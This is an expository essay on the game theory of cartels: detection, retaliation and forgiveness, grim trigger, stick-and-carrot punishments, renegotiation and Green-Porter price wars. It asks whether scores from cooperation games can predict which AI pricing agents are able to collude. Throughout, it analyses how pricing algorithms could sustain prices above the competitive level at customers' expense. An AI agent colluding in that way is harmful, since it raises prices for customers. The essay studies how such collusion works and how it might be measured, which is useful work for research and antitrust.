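# Detection, retaliation and forgiveness as predictors of whether AI agents can collude

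## What are detection, retaliation and forgiveness, and what could they predict?

In game theory, reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. To do this, a player needs three abilities. Detection is telling from the available signals whether a partner has cheated. Retaliation is responding in a way that lowers the cheater's later payoff. Forgiveness is going back to cooperation after a punishment, or choosing not to punish. Economists use much the same ideas to explain cartels. Firms that hold prices above the competitive level are cooperating at their customers' expense, and each could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest.

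Research on collusion now covers software, because firms let programs set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Researchers also have AI agents play cooperation games and score how readily they retaliate or forgive. Whether those scores could predict which agents can collude depends on how closely the games resemble a market.

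### Two games with one structure

The usual cooperation game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so two self-interested players who play a single round will both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. If they play repeatedly and take turns exploiting each other, they average 2.5 points per round, which is still less than the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

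Repetition changes this if the players don't know which round is the last, because what one player does in a round can then affect what the other does in later rounds. If they knew, they would defect in the last round, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

The pricing game has two firms selling similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and customers drift towards the cheaper product without all switching at once. In the version that Calvano and colleagues built, firm 1 sells

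q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for customers who buy neither product. Two prices frame the game. At the Nash price, about 1.473, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, about 1.925, the firms' joint profit is as high as it can be. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive.

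Allow the firms only those two prices, work out the profits from the formula, and a prisoner's dilemma comes out:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Pricing game (profit per period) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 0.337 each |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheater, 0 for the other | 0.368 for the cheater, 0.118 for the other |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 0.223 each |

In both columns, the players earn more together if they all hold back, but each can earn more in a single round by cheating. Axelrod also made this connection, and counted collusion among the cases where cooperation benefits only the participants. A defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 67% in that round, while a firm that drops to the Nash price gains 9%. A firm can also cheat a little or punish a little, which a game with only two moves can't represent. The most profitable single cut lowers the price only to about 1.66 and earns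 0.412, or 22% more than holding back.

Researchers put prices on a scale to compare outcomes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, subtract the Nash price from the average price and divide by the difference between the monopoly and Nash prices, so that 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues do the same with profits, but the two scales are not interchangeable. An average price of 1.775 scores 0.67 on the price index and about 0.87 on the profit index, because profit hardly changes near the monopoly price.

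### Axelrod's vocabulary

Most of the terms for reciprocal play come from a computer tournament that Axelrod organised around 1980. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played a 200-round game against every other program and against a copy of themselves. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries.

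Axelrod put the result down to a few properties. A rule is *nice* if it is never the first to defect. It is *retaliatory* if it defects immediately after an "uncalled for" defection, a phrase he admitted was not precise. *Forgiving* he described informally, as a propensity to cooperate in the moves after the other player has defected. (He also credited tit-for-tat with clarity, meaning that other players could work out what it was doing.)

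That notion of forgiveness covers both returning to cooperation after punishing a defection and not punishing it at all. Tit-for-tat punishes every defection and cooperates again as soon as the other player does. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. By Axelrod's analysis, it would have won the first tournament. It came 24th in the second, partly because of the entry TESTER, which probed for soft opponents and then defected every other move, so tit-for-two-tats never punished it. The distinction also matters for a cartel, because only withholding punishment leaves a price cut unanswered.

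Grim trigger has neither kind of forgiveness. It cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects in every later round. Axelrod called this permanent retaliation. The entry that played it averaged 473 points, near the bottom of the eight nice rules, according to the scores reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015).

Detection is missing from the list. It was automatic in the tournament, because every program could read the full history of moves without error. Axelrod named uncertainty about the other player's last move as one of the complications that the basic game leaves out. In his short adaptation of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, he writes that the less time it takes to detect the other player's choice, the more stable cooperation can be.

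### One price cut, link by link

For firms, reciprocity is better described as a sequence of steps. A firm receives a signal, judges whether its rival has cheated, and punishes the rival if so. Prices later return to their previous level. Detection covers the signal and the judgement.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on letting software set prices, contains a short rule that combines detection, retaliation and forgiveness. A firm using the rule charges the monopoly price if both firms charged the monopoly price last time or both charged the Nash price. Otherwise, it charges the Nash price. Suppose firms A and B both use this rule in the pricing game above, setting one price a week, and B's manager overrides it for a single week.

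In week 1 both firms charge 1.925 and earn 0.337. In week 2 B cuts its price to 1.66 and earns 0.412, while A's sales fall by about 40% and its profit drops to 0.201. If B's price is public, A can use it as the signal. If B gives secret discounts, A's only signal is its own sales, which could fall in much the same way in a bad week for the whole market. If A correctly judges that B cheated, the rule has both firms charge 1.473 in week 3, when each earns 0.223, and return to 1.925 in week 4. B gained about 0.07 from the cut and lost about 0.11 the week after, so the cut was a mistake for any firm that puts enough weight on next week's profit.

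Prices recover only after *both* firms have charged the Nash price, so B has to go through its punishment first. If B's manager had kept charging 1.66, A would have kept charging 1.473.

Any link can break, and the breaks do not all look different from outside:

| What fails | What goes wrong | What the price record looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nothing about the cut reaches A | A stays at 1.925 while B undercuts |
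| Judgement (a miss) | A blames weak demand for its lost sales | A stays at 1.925 while B undercuts |
| Judgement (a false alarm) | A takes weak demand for cheating | A drops to 1.473 although B never cut |
| Punishment | A knows, but does nothing or too little | A stays at or near 1.925 while B undercuts |
| Return | Neither firm goes back up | Both stay at 1.473 |

If agent A keeps its price unchanged after agent B cheats, A may be unable to observe the cheating, may have misread what it observed, or may be unwilling to retaliate. An investigator who has only price data can't distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require knowing what A observed, or running an experiment that tells A outright that B cheated and then records what A does.

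A failed return to cooperation also misleads in another way, because two firms with good detection and prompt retaliation can end up at the Nash price and look like ordinary competitors. Something similar happened in the first tournament when tit-for-tat played JOSS, an entry that followed the same rule but defected 10% of the time after the other player had cooperated. After one such defection on move 6, the two programs took turns punishing each other. Another on move 25 started a second series of alternating defections that filled the gaps in the first, and from then on both programs defected on every move. They finished with 241 and 236 points. Tit-for-tat would have resumed cooperating at any point, but only after the other program had cooperated first.

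If no agent ever cuts its price, there is nothing to detect, retaliate against or forgive. A long period of stable, high prices is therefore poor evidence about any of the three.

### Why a high price is not enough

Collusive capacity is the ability of a set of agents to sustain high prices by making price cuts unprofitable. This ability is distinct from the prices they actually charge. Harrington (2019) makes the same distinction in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it, and writes that "collusion is not the same as charging supracompetitive prices". His counterexample is a group of firms that lobby the government for a price floor, where prices are high but no firm is disciplining any other.

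A less obvious counterexample is software that may not have learned that undercutting is profitable, which Calvano and colleagues describe as a failure to optimise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of simple learning programs and got an average price index of 0.67. They then froze each program and calculated the best possible plan against it, which earned 17.5% more on average than carrying on as before. Prices were therefore high even though cheating would have been profitable, which is not collusive capacity in the sense above.

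Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a different kind of algorithm and found that learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations. Where punishments did not support the high price, a profitable deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These results are not directly comparable with those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who let the cheater follow a plan of any length. Still, the incentive to cheat at a high price can evidently be large, tiny or absent, and we cannot tell which from the price.

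A low price also doesn't rule out the capacity to collude, because two agents charging the Nash price might be able to punish a price cut but never have managed to raise the price.

### Necessity, measurement and prediction

Suppose a game test finds that one agent forgives much more readily than another. Three claims could connect that finding to cartels, and each needs its own evidence.

One is the theoretical claim that firms cannot keep prices high without the component. This already looks doubtful for the return to cooperation, because Harrington's simple example of a collusive rule is a grim trigger, in which a single low price ends the high prices for good. He treats a short price war followed by a return to cooperation as an alternative form of retaliation. Whether a component is necessary may also depend on the setting. One that firms can do without when prices are public might matter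 a good deal when prices are secret.

A test's score may also fail to track the component at all. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from Axelrod's first tournament, which tit-for-tat won, and split the programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, and the program that had originally come second won 30%. When the programs were ranked by how often they outscored their opponents, tit-for-tat came last, because it can never outscore an opponent. None of the programs had changed, so a total score depends as much on the format and the other entrants as on how a program reciprocates. Narrower measures can mislead too, because an agent that copies its opponent's last move will register as both retaliatory and forgiving when moves are visible, without having had to judge anything.

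A component predicts the ability to collude if agents that score higher on it are better able to collude. A component can be necessary for collusion without predicting which agents are better at it. If every agent reads posted prices perfectly, for example, detection could be necessary, but all the agents would have the same detection score, so it couldn't be used to rank them. A component that no cartel needs might still predict well if the agents that have it also plan further ahead.

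Another problem is that a test usually scores one agent, whereas the capacity to collude belongs to a group of agents. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their trained programs with partners from other training runs, with no further learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs had not changed, so a score for any single program could not have explained the drop.

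## Which components are needed when price cuts are plainly visible?

Suppose two firms see each other's prices at the end of each period, which economists call perfect monitoring. Each firm earns 10 per period if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the Nash price. If one firm undercuts the other while the other charges the high price, the firm that undercuts earns 15 in that period.

Whether cheating pays depends on what the firms do afterwards and how much the cheater values future profit. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one period from now and 8.1 if it comes in two.

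### The incentive condition

If both firms play grim trigger, a single cheat sends them to the Nash price for good. A firm that never cheats earns 10 in every period, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns 15 once and then 6 in every later period. Colluding is at least as good as cheating if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, so δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. For other profits, the same steps give

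δ ≥ (cheating profit − colluding profit) / (cheating profit − Nash profit)

At δ = 0.9 the condition holds easily. The cheater gains 5 now but loses 4 in every later period, and those losses have a present value of 36.

Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* that threats of this kind can hold a cartel together. Levenstein and Suslow explain in their encyclopedia entry *Cartels* that rivals in his model see any cheating immediately and respond, so nobody cheats and price wars never happen. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) describe Friedman's work as an early exception in a literature that had mostly studied credible threats without discounting. Without discounting, one period's gain is negligible against an endless future, so a firm has no need to weigh the gain from cheating against later losses.

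Grim trigger never returns to cooperation, and it still sustains the high price. Firms can also punish for a limited time, but then the punishment might be too short:

| Periods at the Nash price after a cheat | Cheater's loss at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ that deters cheating (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | none |
| 2 | 6.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 9.76 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 14.74 | 0.57 |
| All later periods | 36.00 | 0.56 |

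The cheater gains 5 and loses only 4 from one period at the Nash price, so one period does not deter cheating, however patient the firms are. At δ = 0.9, two periods are enough. One period fails because of these particular profits. In the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues, it is enough if δ is above roughly 0.65.

So returning to cooperation isn't needed for collusion to be possible, and returning sooner makes cheating harder to deter. Overlooking some cheats also weakens the threat, although firms can sometimes overlook many and still deter cheating. Suppose the firms use a public lottery after each cheat to decide whether to overlook it. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger would still deter cheating if they overlooked up to 86% of cheats. With a two-period punishment, they could overlook only about 27%. They can't overlook all of them, because a firm that expects no response gains 5 every time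 it cheats.

Detection is necessary too, since a firm can't respond to a price cut it doesn't know about. Perfect monitoring guarantees detection, but not necessarily quickly. If the cheater earns 15 in each of k periods before its rival responds, the condition for grim trigger becomes δᵏ ≥ 5/9. At δ = 0.9, the cartel survives a delay of five periods but not six. An agent that reads prices perfectly but checks them rarely could therefore be a poor colluder.

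The patience that firms need also depends on the market. Levenstein and Suslow consider n firms that share a monopoly profit equally, where a cheater takes the whole profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. Their condition for collusion works out as δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels*, a textbook chapter, derives a similar result for firms that choose quantities instead of prices, with the required δ rising towards 1 as the number of firms grows. Firms that are too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can often sustain a lower one, because they gain less by undercutting it. Collusive capacity is therefore a matter of degree, and the same two agents may have more of it in one market than in another.

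### Would the firms carry out the threat?

The calculation so far assumes that the rival will punish cheating. A firm could threaten to sell below cost forever if anyone cheats, which would deter cheating if the other firms believed it. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring subgame perfection. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if, after every possible history, no firm can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. This includes histories in which a firm has cheated, even if no firm is expected to cheat.

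Grim trigger's threat is credible because neither firm loses anything by punishing. Once someone has cheated, each firm expects the other to charge the Nash price forever, and its own best reply is to charge the Nash price too. Neither firm can restore cooperation by raising its price alone.

Tit-for-tat generally fails, despite its success in Axelrod's tournaments. Suppose firms can charge only the high price or the Nash price, and a firm earns 2 when its rival undercuts it. Firm B cheats once, in week 1. In week 2, A copies B's low price while B copies A's high price, and they swap prices every week after that. From week 2 onwards A earns 15, 2, 15, 2 and so on, which is worth about 88 at δ = 0.9. A would do better not to retaliate, because if it charged the high price in week 2, both firms would earn 10 a week from then on, worth 100.

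Making the firms more or less patient doesn't solve the problem. A is willing to retaliate only if δ is at most 0.625, but the retaliation deters B only if δ is at least 0.625. At exactly 0.625 both conditions hold, but tit-for-tat fails after a week in which both firms charged the low price. Under tit-for-tat they would keep charging it for ever, though either firm could do better by raising its price and starting the alternation. Tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only in games whose payoffs meet exact conditions, which the payoffs in this game don't meet.

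This objection applies to agents that decide afresh each period what to do. Their threat to retaliate may not be credible, because they might work out that overlooking the cheat is more profitable. A program that can only play tit-for-tat will retaliate whether or not retaliation is in its interest. If δ is at least 0.625, another firm that knows this has no reason to cheat first.

### Punishments worse than competition

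The return to cooperation becomes important when firms use punishments harsher than the Nash price. Suppose that after either firm cheats, both cut prices so far that each earns only 3 for one period, then return to the high price. The cheater loses 7 in the punishment period, which discounts to 6.3 at δ = 0.9. This exceeds the 5 it gained, so the punishment deters cheating, which one period at the Nash price did not.

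Both firms go through with the punishment because refusing would lose them more than it gained. With its rival charging so little, a firm could probably earn more than 3 by choosing a different price. It could not earn more than 6, because that is the most it can make against the Nash price and its rival is now charging less than that. But the strategy repeats the punishment whenever a firm refuses to take part. Refusing therefore gains a firm at most 3 now and reduces its next-period profit from 10 to 3, a loss of 7 that is worth 6.3 today.

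Without the return, this punishment would not be credible. If both firms earned 3 in every later period whatever they did, a firm that could earn more by changing its price would lose nothing by doing so.

*Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) calls punishments with this structure stick and carrot. A single period at 3 is much milder than grim trigger, which costs the cheater 36, but firms can make the stick harsher. At δ = 0.5, grim trigger fails because its discounted losses total only 4. One period at zero profit costs 10, or 5 after discounting, which is just enough to deter cheating. The firms will accept this punishment if neither could earn more than 5 by refusing. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes the more general results that the best symmetric stick and carrot is more severe than permanent reversion to the Nash outcome, and that its carrot is the most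 collusive outcome the punishment can support.

How harsh can the stick be? In the MIT OpenCourseWare chapter, firms punish by producing so much that the price falls to zero, and each loses its production costs. A firm that refuses produces nothing and earns zero. Firms will therefore accept a loss as large as the value of the collusion that follows, which in the example at δ = 0.9 is 90. With the harshest punishment that they would accept, the condition for collusion is

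colluding profit ≥ (1 − δ) × cheating profit

For profits of 10 and 15, this gives δ ≥ 1/3. The chapter derives the same condition for a price war that lasts several periods, so a longer, milder war can replace a short, severe one.

If a market allows losses of this size, whether firms need forgiveness depends on how patient they are. When δ is at least 0.56, they can sustain the high price without ever returning to it after a firm cheats. Between 0.33 and 0.56, reverting to the Nash price is too weak a threat, and harsher punishments are credible only if higher profits follow them. Declining to punish doesn't help in either range.

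*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) showed that any outcome that credible threats can sustain can also be sustained by a plan with one path of play for normal times and one punishment for each player. A player receives the same punishment for every offence, and the punishment restarts if the player refuses to go through with it. A firm therefore has to recognise that its rival cheated, but it doesn't have to "make the punishment fit the crime". A test that rewards proportionate retaliation would measure something that this theory does not require.

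### When both firms would rather forgive

In a subgame-perfect punishment, no firm gains by backing out alone, but firms that can talk might back out together. After a cheat at δ = 0.9, each firm's future profits are worth 60 under grim trigger and 100 if the firms ignore the cheat. The stick of 3 has the same problem on a smaller scale, because carrying it out is worth 93. The victim might well propose to overlook the cheat just this once, and the cheater would agree, but a firm that expects this has no reason not to cheat.

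Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this argument into a stricter test of credibility. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer to switch from one of its continuations to another. Grim trigger fails this test, as does any punishment that leaves both firms worse off than collusion, because both would rather return to colluding. Forgiveness in the sense of not punishing is now a threat to the cartel, because two firms that are too ready to forgive can't deter each other from cutting prices.

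McCutcheon (1997) pointed out that banning meetings between firms could help a cartel. If antitrust law makes it costly for firms to meet again after one of them has cheated, they will find it harder to talk their way out of a price war, so the threat of one becomes more believable.

The argument assumes that a pardon doesn't change what the firms expect. If A pardons B for cheating, B learns that A pardons cheating, so the 10 per period they return to may not last. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that the role of history is delicate, and that there could be no threats if the past had no influence on behaviour. Their test is a compromise in which past behaviour can determine which of several continuations the firms follow, but can't keep them in one that both would rather leave.

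Another reply is that a punishment doesn't have to hurt the punisher. Go back to the two-price game, and suppose that after B cheats, B must charge the high price for one period while A undercuts it. A earns 15 and B earns 2, and then both return to the high price. At δ = 0.9:

- B gained 5 by cheating and loses 8 in the next period, worth 7.2, so cheating doesn't pay.
- If B refuses and charges the low price, it earns 6 instead of 2, but it then has to go through the punishment a period later. It gains 4 and loses 7.2.
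- A earns 5 more by punishing than by forgiving, so it would turn down any proposal to skip the punishment.

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that punishments that benefit the punisher can support any outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that ordinary subgame-perfect threats can. Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation, which a review of van Damme's 1989 published version calls "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin accepted van Damme's result in their reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and added that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors as without renegotiation.

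They also maintained that renegotiation still limits collusion in other games. For full collusion to pass their test, each of two firms needs more than a ninth of the joint monopoly profit when they choose quantities, and almost a third when they sell identical goods and compete on price. These limits matter for cartels that split the profit unequally. Two firms that split it equally satisfy both limits if they are patient enough.

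This kind of punishment requires more of the agents than grim trigger or a symmetric stick and carrot, where a firm only has to know that somebody cheated. Both firms have to know who cheated, and the cheater has to keep its price high while its rival takes its customers. A game test could easily score the cheater as naive and the punisher as exploitative, even though their behavior sustains the cartel.

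Cartels whose members can pay each other have a simpler option. If B pays A a fine and both then return to the high price, their joint profit never falls. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) makes this point by extending Levin's observation about employers and workers. Being able to renegotiate before the fine is due doesn't reduce what the parties can achieve, because they have no joint loss to avoid. The result is less secure if they can also renegotiate after a firm has refused to pay.

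Experimental evidence also counts against the prediction that talking undermines punishment. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had people play a two-period game with three prices. In the first period, each player earns 60 if both choose High, but a player who switches to Medium earns 114. In the second period, the players earn 120 each if both choose High, 90 if both choose Medium and 30 if both choose Low. Cheating gains a player 54. The threat of Low in the second period is enough to deter this because it would reduce the cheater's payoff by 90, but the threat of Medium is too weak because it would reduce it by only 30. In theory, players who can talk between the periods will always agree on High for the second, which removes the threat that sustains collusion.

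Collusion was more common when the players could chat between the periods than when they could chat only beforehand. Players did try to avoid the punishment. After one player had cheated on an agreement, someone proposed High for the second period in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of the pairs who discussed such a proposal both chose High. But 73% of the cheated players also told the cheater off, often in strong language. Cooper and Kühn suggest that people kept to their agreements partly to avoid this scolding, a punishment that cost the victims nothing and that nobody could negotiate away.

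The effect seems to depend on free conversation. In a follow-up where players could only send preset messages, allowing renegotiation made little difference to collusion. Cooper and Kühn cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström (2010) in which renegotiation reduced cooperation. Preset messages also led players to make threats that were too weak. Without renegotiation, 90% of their explicit threats were to choose Medium, and collusion died out.

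A reproach also deters cheating only if the person who receives it minds. Of the 76 people who could chat between periods, 20 were reproached at least once. Those 20 cheated on 49% of their agreements overall, and on 52% of the agreements they made after being reproached.

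## What changes when cheating must be inferred from noisy signals?

When a supplier negotiates privately with each customer, its rivals see only their own sales or the general market price. Both also change for reasons unrelated to cheating, so rivals can miss cheating or suspect it when there is none. Economists call this imperfect monitoring.

### Stigler on secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated secret price cutting as the central problem of a cartel. "Enforcement consists basically of detecting significant deviations from the agreed-upon prices," he wrote. He worried much less about retaliation, because he expected rivals to match any cut they knew about. A cartel that detects cuts slowly and incompletely has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting it.

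Rivals sometimes learn of secret discounts through leaks. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, and a firm gives the discount to 100 customers, the rival has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one. With 1,000 customers, the rival is almost certain to hear. Stigler therefore predicted that cartels would charge small buyers the agreed price while members secretly discounted to large ones. When a government opens sealed bids in public and reveals each bidder's price and name, cartel members can see who undercut the agreed price. Other buyers may keep quiet about a discount so that it lasts, or invent one to see whether another seller will match it.

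A firm usually has to infer a rival's price cuts from customers changing suppliers, and some customers would have changed anyway. Stigler supposed that a firm suspects a rival when the firm loses at least one standard deviation more customers than usual and the rival gains at least one standard deviation more of them than its usual share. He estimated that chance alone produces this combination about 10% of the time. In a market with 100 buyers and 10 sellers, where 90% of buyers normally stay with their supplier, a secret price cutter could raise its sales by 5.4% at the expense of any one rival without arousing suspicion, or by about 50% across all nine rivals. If the nine pooled their information, the limit would fall to about 29%, although one of them might itself be cheating.

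More data also makes cheating easier to detect. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. A fair die would produce a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. For 40 losses in 100 rounds, the figure is 2%, and for 400 in 1,000 it is practically zero. But the cheater keeps earning extra profit while the firm gathers that evidence.

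### Price wars in which nobody cheated

Stigler left open how firms should respond to evidence of cheating that might be misleading. In Green and Porter's model (*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, 1984), firms respond with temporary price wars.

Several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce. They all see the market price but not each other's output. The price depends on total output and on a random shift in demand that nobody observes. A firm cheats in this model by overproducing, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.

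The firms agree on a trigger price and begin by each producing its share of a restricted total. As long as the market price stays at or above the trigger, they carry on. If it falls below, they all switch to their Nash outputs for a fixed number of periods, T, whatever the price does in the meantime. Then they go back to restricting output. (Green and Porter's own T also counts the period in which the price fell, so their wars last T − 1 periods.)

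A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger price, the length of the war and the restricted output suitably, the extra risk outweighs the gain, and no firm cheats. Price wars still happen, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger.

Every firm can work out that such a price war is an accident, since nobody had a reason to overproduce and the low price must have come from weak demand. They go through with it anyway because, as with grim trigger, no firm gains by backing out alone, and if they all routinely excused low prices, overproducing would carry no risk.

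In Green and Porter's model, a cartel that is working as intended produces repeated price collapses. They argued that this matters for antitrust policy, because many economists took such collapses as a sign that firms kept trying and failing to form a cartel, which suggested that competition needed no help from the authorities.

### Detection multiplies retaliation

The two-firm example from the previous section shows how good the evidence has to be. Each firm earns 10 per period from colluding, 15 from cheating and 6 at the Nash price. Suppose both firms now see a public signal that is either good or bad. The hit rate, h, is the probability of a bad signal when a firm has cheated. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of a bad signal when neither firm has.

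Let V be the present value of a firm's profits while the firms are colluding, and W their value at the start of a war. A firm that colludes this period can expect

10 + δ[(1 − f)V + fW]

and a firm that cheats can expect

15 + δ[(1 − h)V + hW]

Subtracting one from the other, cheating doesn't pay if

gain from cheating ≤ δ(h − f)(V − W)

where the gain is 5. The condition for perfect monitoring is the special case in which h = 1 and f = 0.

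Detection and retaliation enter this condition as a product. V − W is how much a firm loses from a war, and h − f is how much cheating raises the chance of one. If h equals f, the right-hand side is zero, and no war is long or fierce enough to deter cheating. This happens when firms never suspect each other (h = f = 0) and also when they always do (h = f = 1). Predicting deterrence therefore requires a firm's false-alarm rate as well as its hit rate.

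Take δ = 0.9, h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, so that the signal catches 60% of cheats and wrongly indicates cheating in 10% of honest periods. V and W depend on each other, because a war ends in collusion and collusion sometimes ends in a war:

V = 10 + δ[(1 − f)V + fW]

W = 6(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) + δᵀV

Solving these for different lengths of war gives:

| Periods of war after a bad signal | Expected cost of cheating, δ(h − f)(V − W) | Does it deter a gain of 5? | Average profit if nobody cheats |
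|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | No | 9.42 |
| 4 | 4.73 | No | 9.05 |
| 5 | 5.39 | Yes | 8.92 |
| 10 | 7.39 | Yes | 8.52 |
| All later periods | 9.47 | Yes | 8.11 |

(The averages discount later periods, so they are V multiplied by 1 − δ.)

When the firms could see each other's prices, the threat of a two-period price war was enough to deter cheating, and it cost them nothing because the war never happened. With noisy signals, the war must last five periods, and a false alarm triggers one after ten periods of collusion on average. In the long run, the firms therefore spend a third of their time at war, although neither ever cheats.

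Grim trigger still deters cheating, but the first false alarm ends collusion permanently, which lowers average profit to 8.11. Returning to cooperation is still optional, but it is now worth about 0.8 per period.

A firm that forgives sooner also needs better evidence. With f at 0.1, grim trigger works if h − f is at least about 0.26, whereas a five-period war needs a gap of at least about 0.46. If an agent's signals are poor, a long war may be the only kind that deters its rival.

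### Two ways to forgive, and a third that works better

Firms can also forgive by ignoring some bad signals. If they keep grim trigger but use a public lottery to decide which signals to ignore, they can ignore up to 63% and still deter cheating, compared with 86% under perfect monitoring. Ignoring 63% gives them an average profit of 9.00. This is more than they earn with the five-period war, but only because a war has to last a whole number of periods and five is slightly more than they need. Otherwise, ending wars early and ignoring some bad signals would be equally profitable, because each cuts the expected punishment to the minimum that still deters cheating.

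At that minimum, δ(h − f)(V − W) is exactly 5, so false alarms cost each firm δf(V − W), or 5f/(h − f), in every period of collusion. The highest average profit that firms can get from a given signal is therefore

colluding profit − gain from cheating / (h/f − 1)

For h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the limit is 10 − 5/5 = 9. It doesn't depend on the discount factor, so although firms must be patient enough to reach it, extra patience doesn't raise it. If h were only 0.2, the limit would be 5, less than the 6 they earn by competing. Collusion is worthwhile in this example only if a bad signal is more than 2.25 times as likely after cheating as after honest play.

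The calculations so far take h and f as given, but the firms in Green and Porter's model choose their trigger price. A lower trigger gives them fewer false alarms, but they miss more cheating. Suppose the signal is normally distributed and cheating lowers its mean by 1.53 standard deviations, which is consistent with f = 0.1 and h = 0.6. If the firms lower the trigger until f is 1%, h falls to about 21%. They then miss almost four in five cheats, but they are better off because a bad signal is 21 times as likely after cheating as without it, up from 6 times. Grim trigger still deters cheating, and the average profit is 9.67. Shortening the price war to 13 periods raises the average profit only to 9.75.

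With grim trigger, the firms can lower the trigger further, until the false-alarm rate is about 0.5% and the hit rate about 15%. Their average profit is then about 9.82. A 13-period war wouldn't deter cheating at such a low hit rate. So the best rule of this type in the example never returns to cooperation, and it is lenient only in how much evidence the firms require before they punish.

Pearce (1992), quoted by yyasuda (2010) in *Green Porter model and APS1986*, explains that in general, if firms punish mildly, they must punish after a wider range of signals, and this wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. Pearce also notes Porter's finding that permanent reversion is often the best trigger strategy. The common intuition that noise favours forgiving players holds when the quality of the evidence is fixed, but if players can choose how much evidence they require before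 punishing, noise may favour those who require strong evidence and then punish harshly.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) extended the argument to punishments worse than the Nash outcome, which let firms set a stricter trigger. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that the best symmetric scheme has two regimes, collusion and price war, and that the latest price alone determines whether firms stay in their current regime or switch. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, called this all-or-nothing pattern the "bang-bang" property and showed that it applies to a wide class of games.

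During such a war, firms produce far more than their Nash outputs, because a very low price makes a return to collusion more likely. As with stick-and-carrot punishments, the return rewards firms for carrying out the punishment, but here it depends on a noisy price. Unlike in a fixed-length war, firms have to judge from that price whether everyone is taking part, just as they had to judge whether everyone was restricting output.

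### When faster reactions make collusion harder

Under perfect monitoring, a firm that responds sooner is better at deterring cheating. Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that noise can reverse this. In their model, two firms produce an identical good, and collusion becomes impossible as the time between their decisions shrinks towards zero, if:

- information about the market arrives as a continuous noisy stream, without sudden events
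- the firms can change their output quickly in response
- the signals depend only on total output, not on what each firm produced.

Making decisions more often can undermine collusion because false alarms accumulate faster. Suppose the firms start making decisions four times as often. A cheater gains only a quarter as much before its rival can respond, so the firms need only a quarter of the deterrent in each period. But each decision relies on much noisier data. When periods are already short, the false-alarm rate per decision falls only by about half, so the firms have roughly twice as many false alarms per month. If they keep shortening the periods, false alarms eventually use up all the profit from colluding.

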